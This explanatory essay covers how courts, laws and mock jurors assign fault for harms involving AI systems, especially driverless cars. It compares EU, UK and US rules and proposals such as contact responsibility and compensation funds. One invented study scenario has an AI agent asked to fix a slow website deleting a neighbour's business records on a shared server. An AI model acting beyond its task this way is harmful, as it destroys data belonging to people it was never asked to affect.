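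Even after 2027, the two duties will not apply directly to the driverless taxi, because the EU regulates cars under separate vehicle laws. They probably won't apply to the bakery's bookkeeping agent either, because it does not look like a high-risk system.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed these duties, also added a ban that deals with jailbreaks much more directly. Companies may not sell AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. The company must allow for foreseeable attempts to get round its safeguards and correct misuse that it observes or that people report. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator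 AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

A company accused of breaking this ban could not simply answer that its terms of use forbid such images. But if its safeguards matched the state of the art and demonstrably worked, the company would not be in breach just because one user evaded them.

The AI Act can also affect compensation indirectly. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. This resembles negligence per se in American law. From December 2027, someone injured by a high-risk system could use a breach of Article 15 of the Act to invoke this presumption.

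### Britain: the insurer pays first

Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* requires the insurer to pay anyone who suffers injury or property damage when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, with a few exceptions such as damage to the car. The victim does not need to prove a defect or carelessness. The car need only have partly caused the accident, so the insurer cannot avoid paying by showing that another driver was also to blame. The insurer pays first and can then claim against that driver or the manufacturer.

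The victim's own fault still reduces the payment. The court treats the car's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault and compares it with the victim's conduct, as it would in a claim against a human driver.

The Act treats the car's users more strictly. The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident was caused entirely by that person negligently letting the car drive itself when it was inappropriate to do so. A policy can also exclude or limit claims by insured people who tampered with the software or failed to install an update they should have known was safety-critical. If the tampering injures a stranger, the insurer must still pay them, but can recover the money from the person responsible as far as the policy allows.

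In April 2024, the Act covered only cars the government had listed as able to drive themselves safely. A car is driving itself only if nobody needs to monitor it, so the Act would not cover a crash on Autopilot like McGee's.

### California, Colorado and Congress

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts says that the law takes effect on 1 January 2026 and that some AI developers had tried this defence.

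The law explicitly preserves the other defences. A company may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The taxi company could therefore still blame the motorist, and OpenAI could still argue that a user's jailbreak was unforeseeable. A company might also try to revive the banned defence by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what its AI did. Courts will have to decide when that is a permitted argument about foreseeability and when it is the banned defence.

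The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires courts to divide fault between an AI system's developer and its deployer according to how much each was to blame, but only in cases brought under the state's discrimination laws. The cases must concern automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance or health care. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows.

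A developer is liable under this provision only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, advertised or otherwise provided for. If an employer used shift-scheduling software to rank job applicants in a way that disadvantaged older people, the software's developer would not be liable, even if it should have foreseen this. The provision is much more generous to developers than product liability law, under which a foreseeable misuse usually does not defeat a claim.

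Colorado's new AI law is stricter about contracts. It generally voids an agreement between a developer and a deployer that one will cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts, although either can still buy insurance. The law replaces an earlier Colorado AI act and drops its duty of reasonable care, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026). It leaves ordinary product liability law in place, so it would not affect liability for a crash.

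Congress had not passed a liability law for self-driving cars by May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig. The most significant bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, passed a House subcommittee 12 to 11. It would require manufacturers to submit detailed evidence that their cars are safe, but it would not create liability rules or protect compliant companies from lawsuits. State law would still determine how much another driver's fault counts.

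The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, comes closer to dealing with misuse. It would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers and make deployers liable for harm if they deliberately misused or substantially modified a system. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by early January 2027, when a new Congress begins.

### One crash under four sets of rules

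Suppose the motorist in the driverless-taxi case was speeding and has no money or insurance. As before, the careless pedestrian is 20% at fault, the motorist 50%, and the taxi company, which built the defective software itself, 30%. The pedestrian's $100,000 loss consists of $40,000 in medical bills and lost pay and $60,000 for pain and suffering.

| Place | Who pays her | What she collects | Who bears the driver's $50,000 share |
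|---|---|---|---|
| EU country that has enacted the directive | The taxi company | $80,000 | The taxi company |
| Britain | The taxi's insurer | $80,000 | The insurer |
| California | The taxi company | $50,000 | The company bears $20,000 and the pedestrian $30,000 |
| Colorado | The taxi company | $30,000 | The pedestrian |

The EU figure assumes that the court reduces her compensation by exactly her 20% share, though the directive sets no formula. In California, the company owes $32,000 of her economic loss, which is all of it except her own share, plus 30% of the $60,000. The new California and Colorado laws do not affect either state's result, because the company never needed to claim that its software acted autonomously and nobody is suing for discrimination.

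If the speeding driver could pay, the pedestrian could recover $80,000 in all four places. The European and British rules mainly protect her if he can't pay, and spare her from pursuing him if he can. The taxi company could try to recover some of the money from him under national law. In Britain, the insurer would take over the pedestrian's claim against him. The Act's wording appears to allow the insurer to recover the full $80,000, because that is what he would have owed her.

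If the software had worked perfectly and the taxi could not have stopped in time, the pedestrian would have no defect claim in the EU, California or Colorado, and no good negligence claim against the company. In Britain, the insurer might still have to pay, because the Act requires only that the taxi at least partly caused the accident. The Act does not define "caused", so a court would have to decide whether a car that made no mistake can cause an accident.

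## How jurors divide blame between people and AI

In most American injury trials, the jury decides each party's share of fault as a finding of fact. A rule such as comparative negligence only converts those shares into damages. If jurors misjudge how much an AI system's failure should count against its maker, the victim gets the wrong sum under any of these rules. Suppose the jury in the driverless-taxi case moved ten percentage points of fault from the company to the pedestrian. She would collect $70,000 instead of $80,000 even under the European directive, which makes the company cover the motorist's share.

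Some jurors may think the AI system itself was to blame, but the law gives them no way to assign it fault. Jurors do not face this difficulty in other cases.

### An experiment with 199 mock jurors

In an experiment published in November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that blame. They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and first taught them a simplified test of legal fault based on carelessness, causation and foreseeability.

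Each participant then judged two of four invented cases, all with a $100,000 loss. This produced 398 records, and in 389 of them the participant passed a comprehension check on the case.

| Case | What happened | Records that blamed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them an AI system, and posted the recordings. A scammer used one to trick her husband into paying a ransom. | 15.6% |
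| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignored an AI system's warning to see a doctor. He followed its diet and a friend's advice to fast, and the fasting put him in hospital. | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a novelist's unpublished book to an AI system, which later reproduced long excerpts for other users. The publisher cancelled the book. | 39.6% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix a slow website. It deleted a neighbour's business records from the server they shared. | 37.1% |

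In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system. In the second, they learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three. In the third, they learned how the law converts fault shares into payments and divided the fault a final time, while an on-screen calculator showed what each defendant would owe.

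Of the 190 participants whose records both passed the check, 69 (about 36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. They did this much more often in the last two cases, where the company had contributed to the harm. One participant put 65% of the fault for the data loss on the AI and declined to blame the company separately because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

Blaming an AI does not seem to depend on believing that it has a mind. Participants rated how far the AI systems they use can plan, control themselves and feel pain or pleasure. Those ratings were almost unrelated to how much participants blamed the AI.

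### Where the AI's share goes

In the manuscript case, three participants first divided the blame identically, assigning 10% to the novelist, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. When they could no longer blame the AI, they reassigned its 15% in three different ways. The table shows the results and the payments that would follow under comparative negligence and several liability.

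| What the participant did | Novelist | Company | Editor | Company owes | Both defendants owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Raised every share roughly in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Moved blame to the novelist and editor | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The third participant's answer is the most surprising. Removing the AI left 15 points to reassign, yet the company's share fell by ten points while the novelist's rose by 15 and the editor's by ten. If the editor had no money, the novelist would collect $30,000, compared with $55,000 if the company had absorbed the AI's share. The gap would be much wider in a state where a defendant with at least 51% of the fault must pay all the recoverable damages, because the company would owe $90,000 at 55% but only $30,000 at 30%.

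Nguyen and colleagues call this shift "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways. In the first, they assume that the company should absorb all of the AI's blame. By that measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 records where the AI had received blame, or 73%. It went only to the user in 31 records, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. In the second, they allow for people who scale up everyone's share. By that measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 records, or 27%, after excluding two in which the AI had received all the blame.

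The 73% figure depends on a debatable idea of who should answer for an AI. One argument for it is an analogy with employment, where an employer generally answers for an employee's share of the fault as well as its own. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, which put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. But courts have not generally treated AI systems as employees, and in an ordinary negligence case a company answers only for its own carelessness. A juror who thinks the company was careful therefore has no obvious reason to give it the AI's share.

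The 27% figure is therefore better evidence that removing the AI changes how people compare the remaining parties, though even this figure may be too high. Nobody in the experiment divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some people could have changed their answers even if the AI had not been removed.

Leakage would be invisible in a real trial, because a verdict form has no line for the AI. A jury that blamed the AI could assign part of the AI's share of the fault to the victim. Earlier research on real jurors makes this plausible. Valerie Hans, whose work Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of people who had been injured.

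### What jurors do near a legal threshold

Participants were better at ranking the parties than at choosing percentages. They answered questions about whether each party had caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have done so. When they judged one party worse than another on these questions, they gave it at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. But when they judged two parties alike, they gave them shares within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% under random shuffling. These results support the doubt that juries can tell 50% from 51%.

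Jurors might also deliberately change the percentage of fault they assign to get around a rule they think is unfair. To test this, the researchers described one rule with a threshold, such as contributory negligence or joint and several liability, to about two-thirds of participants. The rest learned only about rules under which payments change gradually.

Few people moved their answer across a threshold after learning what it did. Ten of 258 records (3.9%) changed sides, compared with three of 131 (2.3%) in the group that had not heard about a threshold. Nine of the ten changes helped the victim. After adjusting for participants' starting answers, hearing about a threshold raised the chance of a final answer on the victim's side of it by 3.9 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 7.6). None of the four rules had a clear effect by itself.

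Some of the changes still look deliberate. One participant raised the company's share in the manuscript case from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it liable for the whole recoverable sum. The participant explained that the company might have assured the editor that the data would be safe, though the case mentioned no such assurance. Another cut a victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to avoid the bar on recovery, and repeated the earlier reasons almost word for word. None of the participants who explained moving a share across a threshold acknowledged the rule or its effect on the payment.

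Best and Donohue's 2012 study of real verdicts suggests a stronger effect. Juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% in states where victims recover nothing at 51% fault than in states with pure comparative negligence. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, this doesn't prove that the 51% rule changed the verdicts. Lawyers in those states may avoid taking a case to trial if the victim looks mostly to blame.

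The experiment probably understates the effect. Participants had already divided the fault twice before they heard the rule, and the survey reminded them of their previous answers, which they may have been reluctant to change. Not all courts let jurors learn about a bar, but real jurors who do learn about it hear about it before they vote. The test of contributory negligence was also weak, because only 23% of the relevant records gave the victim between 1% and 20% of the fault, the range in which the researchers expected people to be tempted to change the share to zero.

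### The proposal for joint and several liability

Nguyen and colleagues want legislators to apply joint and several liability to anyone who carelessly deploys or uses a generative AI system and so helps cause a harm that cannot be split into separate injuries. If blame shifts from the AI to a user who can't pay, the victim could still collect from the company. Such an exception has precedents in Nevada and Oregon, which generally use several liability in negligence cases but keep joint and several liability for some kinds of pollution.

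Of the 68 records from participants who learned about joint and several liability, only two moved the company from no fault to some. This is fairly reassuring given the concern that jurors would invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. In one of the two, the participant had blamed the user for everything in the fake-kidnapping case, then switched to 10% for the victim, 10% for the company and 80% for the user without giving a reason. The company went from owing nothing to owing up to $90,000. The estimated effect of the rule was only 0.6 percentage points, but its interval ran up to 7.5, so a larger effect is possible.

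The proposal also does nothing when blame shifts to the victim alone, as it did in 23 of the 97 records. In the third participant's example, the novelist could still recover only $75,000 instead of $90,000. A clearer jury instruction might help more. Participants learned that the AI could not bear fault, but nobody told them to consider whether its behaviour showed that the company had been careless. A judge could tell jurors to consider this without changing who pays an insolvent defendant's share. Another experiment could easily test such an instruction.

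Nguyen and colleagues accept that their proposal could slow innovation by smaller AI companies, but think stronger incentives for safety outweigh this drawback. They measured how people assign fault, not how companies respond to liability, so their data cannot settle this trade-off.

The participants also differed from a typical jury. All had at least a bachelor's degree and long experience with online studies, and had passed a test of arithmetic and reading. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 gave up. The 199 who remained read a paragraph about each case and decided alone. A real jury hears witnesses and lawyers for days, then discusses how to divide the blame, and that discussion might correct an eccentric view or spread it.

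### When a person and a car share the driving

Psychologists have studied blame in car crashes for longer, and in one of the best-known results, people blamed the machine less than the human driver. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) described crashes in which a car with two drivers, one in charge and one ready to step in, killed a pedestrian. Either driver could be a person or the car's own system. Participants rated on 100-point scales how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. Some rated the car itself and others rated its manufacturer.

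In one kind of crash, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, and it made little difference whether that driver was a person or a machine. In the other kind, both were at fault because the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in. The table gives the average ratings for this second kind of crash, from a study of 779 Americans.

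| Who was driving | Blame for the car or its maker | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 36.3 | 75.7 |
| A person, with the car as backup | 48.5 | 72.8 |
| The car, with a person as backup | 59.5 | 70.2 |
| The car alone | 75.6 | 32.6 |

A car driving alone that failed to avoid a pedestrian received as much blame as a person who did the same. Adding a careless human driver cut the car's blame by 16 points or more, while the human received nearly as much blame as a human driving alone. Another study, with 786 people, found the same pattern. When both drivers were machines, each received a blame rating of about 68, but a machine paired with a person received 53 or 57.

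The third row resembles a crash on Tesla's Autopilot. If a jury divided the fault in proportion to those ratings, the driver would get 54% and the company 46%. An injured driver would then recover nothing in a state with modified comparative negligence. With an even split, the same driver would recover half the loss in most of those states. This conversion is rough, because participants rated each driver separately and the ratings did not have to add up to 100. But it shows that even a modest tendency to excuse the machine could decide a case. The *Benavides* jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver, though his behaviour was much worse than failing to step in.

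Awad and colleagues worried that juries would be too lenient with carmakers and so do little to make shared driving safer. They compared this with the years before the 1960s, when people blamed drivers for crash injuries and manufacturers had little reason to build cars that protected their occupants. They thought federal safety rules might be needed.

It is unclear why a human's mistake should reduce the blame for a machine. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's research summary, *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, suggests that the public does not yet see AI as an independent agent that can decide freely. That can't be the whole explanation, because participants blamed a machine as much as a person when only the machine had made a mistake. They also rated the human and machine drivers as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine do not explain the effect either. The effect disappeared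 in a third study, with 973 people, in which the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five.

Later research on shared driving has produced conflicting results. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, 250 participants mainly blamed the drivers, although they recognised that automation had made it harder for drivers to react. Participants pointed to the user manual, which suggests that a carmaker's written instructions can influence how people assign blame even if few drivers could follow them. Most participants had rarely or never driven such a car, and their views might change with experience. But in a study described in the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021), people were more likely to blame the automation and the manufacturer than the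 human.

### When the car drives alone

People usually blame an automated driver more than a human one when the two don't share the driving. At Cardiff University, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues showed 206 people 18 traffic incidents, from near misses to major accidents, with either a person or an automated system in control. Participants usually blamed the system more for the same actions. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Franklin, Awad and Lagnado that also found more blame for automated drivers across the situations it covered. This result doesn't contradict the study of shared driving, which Awad also worked on, because that study compared a person and a machine that made mistakes in the same crash, while the 2021 study compared separate drivers in similar crashes.

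Legal training does not seem to remove the difference. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, 933 trial judges considered identical accidents and assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to one with a human driver. This matters because judges decide some cases themselves and determine whether weak claims reach a jury.

Jurors may blame a company even when its car did nothing wrong. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, Marchant and Bazzi (2020) drew on earlier lawsuits against vehicle makers and concluded that manufacturers are right to be concerned about what juries will do, including in crashes that the automated vehicle did not cause. Experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues support this concern. They found that people considered automated vehicles that were not at fault more liable than human-driven vehicles in the same position.

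When there is no driver to blame, people also hold parties outside the car responsible. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 people rated how much five parties were to blame after a vehicle hit a pedestrian. When the car was fully autonomous, they put little blame on its user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government. A court might not be able to divide fault the same way, because a government body that is not liable for its road rules may not have to pay anything.

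### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from who else participants can blame. They can easily blame a driver who should have been watching the road, so they blame the machine less. A driverless car has no such driver. Nguyen's scenarios had no driver either, but they had a careless user and a careless victim, and some participants shifted blame to those people when blaming the AI was no longer an option.

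How much people know about an accident also affects whom they blame. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, by Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, reports an experiment with 2,647 people, who blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers when given few details. Blame also depended heavily on how much effort the driver had made to prevent the accident. The effect of detail may explain why Awad's participants, who knew exactly which driver had made which mistake, treated a person and a machine alike when only one had erred. A trial supplies far more detail than a short description, so evidence from the car's log could reduce a jury's initial suspicion of the machine. If the company withholds the log, jurors may assume it would hurt the company's case.

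However, jurors may blame the AI more if they expect more of the technology. A human driver has little chance of avoiding a pedestrian who jumps out without warning, but jurors may expect a machine to react in time. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) connect blame with how capable people believe the vehicle to be. If they are right, a company that advertises superhuman reactions could increase its own share of the fault.

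Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, registered a South Korean experiment with 6,200 people acting as judges in night-time crashes. They completed it in March 2026. Each participant watched short animations of six crashes and divided the fault between an injured driver or pedestrian and a defendant vehicle. The vehicle had either a human driver or an automated one, and some of the automated cars could predict crashes better than people or had an advanced night camera. The victim's own fault also varied.

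The design is much closer to a comparative-negligence verdict than separate blame ratings are, because every point of blame taken off the vehicle goes to the victim. It can show whether people demand more of a better-equipped car, and whether a victim's rule-breaking counts for less when the other driver is a machine. One group of 2,000 made the same decisions without legal language, to test whether thinking like a judge changes the result. South Korean participants may not divide fault as an American jury would, but no other experiment described here tests the driverless-taxi problem so closely.

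## Whether AI companies should pay even when someone else was at fault

When a jury blames a motorist or pedestrian for most of a crash, the AI company owes less, and in some states it may owe nothing. *The End of Accidents* (Wansley, 2021) proposes ending this for driverless cars through a system called contact responsibility. Driverless car companies would pay for every crash in which their vehicles touch another vehicle, a person or property, "regardless of fault, cause, or comparative negligence".

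In the driverless-taxi case, the company would owe the pedestrian her full $100,000, even though the jury assigned it only 30% of the fault. If the motorist had hit the taxi, the company would also have to pay for his injuries and the damage to his car.

### Why the defence might discourage safer design

Wansley started from crash data and found in 2021 that the most advanced automated vehicles rarely caused crashes but often failed to avoid preventable ones caused by other people's mistakes. Waymo's later records support the first finding, but the second fits Waymo less well now that its cars seem to avoid most intersection crashes.

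If nearly every remaining crash involves a negligent human, and that negligence reduces or cancels the claim, a company saves little by preventing these crashes. Wansley therefore expects companies not to develop the technology to prevent them. Other scholars have proposed making it easier for victims to sue, but Wansley objects that their plans either ignore comparative negligence or keep some form of it. A company that paid for every contact would have a reason to make any safety improvement that cost less than the harm it prevented.

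Waymo's record is evidence against the strict claim that companies guard against other people's mistakes only when they have to pay for them. Its cars avoid many crashes that other people's mistakes would otherwise cause, even though the rules seldom make Waymo pay for such crashes. The company has other reasons to prevent them, including protecting its passengers, permits and expensive cars. Those reasons may still not make a company careful enough, especially one that discloses little about its crashes.

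Because the rule depends only on contact, it applies even when a drunk driver hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light. It does not apply when two other vehicles collide after a robotaxi stops badly on a freeway, even if the robotaxi was the main cause, so ordinary negligence law would still have to cover that crash. But contact is much easier to prove than fault, so it would matter less that companies write the accounts of their own crashes.

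### When a safety feature pays for itself

Suppose a feature would cost a robotaxi company $60,000 and prevent $200,000 in losses from crashes, all started by negligent humans. Installing it would leave society $140,000 better off. The company would gain only if it would otherwise have to pay more than $60,000, or 30%, of those losses.

| Share of the losses the company bears | What the feature saves the company | Company's gain or loss after paying for the feature |
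|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | −$60,000 |
| 10% | $20,000 | −$40,000 |
| 50% | $100,000 | +$40,000 |
| 100% | $200,000 | +$140,000 |

A company that bears half the losses would install this feature, but it would reject one that cost $120,000 and prevented the same crashes, even though society would still gain $80,000. The company's gain equals society's only if the company bears all the losses.

### If a court finds the omission negligent

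A court could find an AI company negligent for leaving out a safety feature that costs much less than the harm it prevents. The company might then have to pay even when a human was also careless.

How much the company would pay depends on who was hurt and where. Suppose the careless drivers suffer $120,000 of the losses, and blameless passengers and bystanders suffer the other $80,000. Juries put 40% of the fault on the company and 60% on the drivers, who have no money.

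| Rule | Company pays the careless drivers | Company pays the blameless victims | Total | Worth installing the feature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified comparative negligence, several liability | $0 | $32,000 | $32,000 | No |
| Pure comparative negligence, several liability | $48,000 | $32,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
| Pure comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $48,000 | $80,000 | $128,000 | Yes |
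| Contact responsibility | $120,000 | $80,000 | $200,000 | Yes |

Negligence law can therefore give the company enough reason to install the feature, but not everywhere. The table also assumes that every victim with a good claim brings it and wins. If only half did, the company would pay $40,000 under pure comparative negligence with several liability, and leaving the feature out would again be cheaper. Punitive damages can increase what a company pays, as they did for Tesla in *Benavides*, but few companies can expect an award like that for leaving out one feature.

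Negligence law also works better for features that already exist. A victim can point to a rival's camera or braking system, but would struggle to prove that the company was careless not to invent something. Contact responsibility would give the company a reason to look for ways to prevent crashes that nobody yet knows how to avoid.

### Accidents that both sides can prevent

Having the company pay for everything may have a drawback, because others can prevent crashes too. Economists ask which rule leads both sides to take the right amount of care. Suppose a robotaxi and a human driver regularly meet at a junction. If neither takes care, crashes cost the driver an average of $100 a year. That falls to $60 if one of them takes care and to $30 if both do. Care costs each side $20 a year, so the total cost is lowest, at $70, when both take care.

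| Rule | Does the company take care? | Does the driver take care? | Total yearly cost | Who bears the remaining crash losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | Yes | $80 | The driver |
| Company always pays | Yes | No | $80 | The company |
| Negligence | Yes | Yes | $70 | The driver |
| Company pays unless the driver was careless | Yes | Yes | $70 | The company |

Under a negligence rule, the company spends $20 on care because it would otherwise owe a careful driver $60. The driver then knows he will bear any remaining loss, so he spends $20 to cut it from $60 to $30. If the company always has to pay, he has no financial reason to be careful.

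Talley's preliminary working paper *Automatorts* (2019) applies this kind of analysis to roads that driverless cars share with people. A driverless car's precautions are mostly decisions its designers made earlier, so Talley thinks courts must judge the design rather than how carefully the software drove at the time. With that change, negligence can still lead both sides to take efficient care, and so can strict liability if the victim's own fault counts as a defence. Strict liability without that defence leaves people too careless.

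Talley does not consider either rule better in every respect. If the company pays for crashes that nobody could have prevented at a reasonable cost, while human drivers pay only when they are negligent, fewer people will switch to driverless cars. In the junction example, the choice of rule determines whether the company or the driver bears the last $30.

These results depend on people responding to the threat of bearing a loss. In the simple model, everyone takes care under a good rule, so no company ever needs to blame a careless victim, but in practice some drivers still run red lights.

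Suppose the driver at the junction is careless whatever the law says. The company could still cut the expected loss from $100 to $60 by spending $20 on precautions. Under contributory negligence, it owes him nothing whether or not it takes them, so it doesn't. If a jury would put 10% of the fault on the company, spending the $20 would save it only $10 in damages, so it still wouldn't. Contact responsibility would make it spend the $20.

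Contact responsibility costs $10 a year more than negligence if drivers respond to liability and $20 a year less if they don't. Much of the disagreement between Wansley and Talley is about which kind of driver is more common in the crashes that remain.

Careful drivers can protect careless ones to some extent, because a company builds the same car for everybody. If it skimped on brakes, careful drivers could claim their full losses, so the company has a reason to fit good brakes in every car. But their claims give it little reason to develop software that predicts who is about to run a red light.

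### A model with drivers, a carmaker and a lawmaker

*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) models in more detail how people and companies react to each other. A lawmaker who wants to minimise the total cost of crashes and care first sets one standard of care for driverless cars and another for human drivers. A single manufacturer then chooses how good its sensors will be. Finally, each human driver decides how careful to be, weighing the effort of taking care against their share of any crash loss.

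The share of driverless cars in traffic determines how often they meet human drivers and each other. If they make up 20% of traffic, 64% of encounters are between two human drivers, 32% are between a human driver and a driverless car, and 4% are between two driverless cars.

When a driverless car and a human driver crash, the model divides the loss by a formula:

company's share = (A ÷ a) ÷ (A ÷ a + H ÷ h)

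Here *a* and *h* are the care the car and the driver took, and *A* and *H* are the standards the lawmaker set for them. If the car took twice as much care as the driver and the standards are equal, the company bears a third of the loss. If the lawmaker doubles the human standard, the company's share falls to a fifth. If the lawmaker halves it instead, the company bears half.

Di and colleagues found that human drivers could become less careful if they thought the roads had become safer, which economists call moral hazard. They also found that well-chosen standards can make everyone better off. Contact responsibility would in effect set the company's share at 100%. In this model, the only burden on a human driver meeting a driverless car would then be the effort of taking care, so the driver would take as little care as possible.

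This supports the worry about human care, but the model's results come from equations and invented numbers, not from observing how people drive. The model assumes that drivers always recognise a driverless car and that this doesn't change how they drive around other people. In its formula, the company's share also never falls to zero, so it leaves out the situation that concerns Wansley most, in which a careless victim recovers nothing.

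### Paying the state

In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, looks further ahead, to when every car drives itself. He argues that ordinary strict liability would then achieve almost nothing. Suppose two cars collide and each owner loses $25,000, so the crash costs society $50,000. Under strict liability, each owner pays the other $25,000, so both still end up $25,000 worse off, just as they would with no liability.

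Making the manufacturers pay does not help. In Shavell's model, they pass the expected cost on to buyers as a fee per mile, so each buyer still faces only half the cost of a crash. Buyers therefore want too little safety and travel too far. Shavell proposes that each side pay its $25,000 to the state instead of to the other side. Each side then bears $50,000, its payment plus its own loss, and has a reason to prevent any crash it could avoid for less.

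Victims would have to rely on their own insurance, which is one reason the idea has little chance of becoming law. Wagner, in *Double Liability for Autonomous Verhicles?*, calls it outlandish as a practical proposal and notes that Shavell admits its appeal is limited. Wagner also questions whether the theory can be right, since it would mean that legal systems have been wrong for more than two thousand years to compensate victims. Shavell showed in 1980 that no ordinary liability rule gives both sides the right incentives to take care and to limit how much they do a risky activity, and payments to the state are a way around that problem.

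Shavell's argument also reveals a weakness in contact responsibility that would grow as robotaxis replace human drivers. When a robotaxi collides with a human driver and each side loses $25,000, the company pays for both losses, so it bears the full $50,000 and the driver bears nothing. But if two companies' robotaxis collide and each company pays the other's losses, each bears only half the total cost and has less incentive to prevent the crash. This problem would not arise when a robotaxi hits a pedestrian or another car from the same fleet.

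### Paying through a fund

*Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Abraham and Rabin, 2019) proposes a system based on workers' compensation, under which American employers pay for injuries at work without anyone having to prove fault. Manufacturers would finance a national fund for all injuries that arise from the operation of highly automated vehicles, which can drive themselves without a human ready to take over. The system would begin when these made up about 25% of all registered vehicles, or about 70 million of the roughly 280 million in the United States.

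Their own summary, Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2018), gives their proposed limits. The fund would pay all medical bills, plus up to $1 million for lost wages, $500,000 for permanent or long-term injuries and $1 million for a death. It would not pay for damaged property. Victims could not sue over vehicle defects, but they could still seek punitive damages.

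Human fault would still matter in a few cases. The fund would not cover an injury that the vehicle's owner caused by carelessly neglecting maintenance, altering the software or failing to install an update. In rare cases, it might refuse to compensate a pedestrian or cyclist who was so much to blame that the injury did not really arise from the vehicle's operation. Wansley's version of contact responsibility makes no such allowance.

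When an automated vehicle and a conventional one collide, Abraham and Rabin would either let the conventional vehicle's driver claim from the fund or require that driver to carry insurance that pays regardless of fault. They prefer either option to a lawsuit. People riding in the automated vehicle would claim from the fund and could no longer sue a negligent human driver.

A shared fund could easily weaken each manufacturer's reasons to be careful, because its rivals would help pay for its crashes. Abraham and Rabin would charge manufacturers by market share at first, and later by how often and how seriously their vehicles hurt people. Manufacturers would then also gain from research into crashes that can't yet be avoided.

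The two plans are for different periods. Wansley is concerned about driverless cars that share the road with careless people now. Abraham and Rabin's system would begin later, when there would be fewer human drivers to blame. They expect most disputes then to be about software, which would be expensive and difficult for juries to judge.

### Whether people would take less care

Contact responsibility might make people more careless around driverless cars, because the company would pay for the harm. Abraham and Rabin partly answer this concern by arguing that the threat of a lawsuit already does little to make drivers careful, since insurers pay nearly all the claims and the driver mainly faces a higher premium later. Drivers also want to avoid injury, fines and prison, whoever pays for the damage.

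But contact responsibility would weaken the effect of premiums too. If nobody can claim against a driver who hits a robotaxi, the driver's insurer pays nothing and has less reason to raise the driver's premium. A Cato Institute essay that favours making carmakers pay for accidents would rely on premiums to improve people's driving. For premiums to do that, insurers would have to base them on how people drive, or on police findings of fault, instead of on claims.

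Shavell's idea of paying the state suggests another way to keep both sides careful. Suppose a driver who is 80% at fault loses $50,000 in a crash with a robotaxi. The company could pay the driver $10,000 and the state $40,000. It would still bear the whole loss, and the driver would receive no more than under pure comparative negligence. But somebody would have to decide each side's share of the fault, which contact responsibility is meant to avoid.

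### Paying wrongdoers and fraudsters

Many people would find it unfair for a company to compensate a drunk driver who ran into its parked car. The argument about incentives does little to address this objection, because it justifies making the company bear the cost but not giving the money to the person who caused the crash. In many of these cases, such as when a robotaxi is waiting at a red light, the company could not have prevented the crash.

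Supporters can reply that nobody knows in advance which crashes are preventable, and that courts make mistakes when they try to decide which ones were. A company that pays for every crash will look for improvements no judge would have thought of, such as brighter rear lights or a better choice of lane. Splitting the payment with the state would also answer much of the objection that this is unfair, because the careless driver would not profit from the company's liability.

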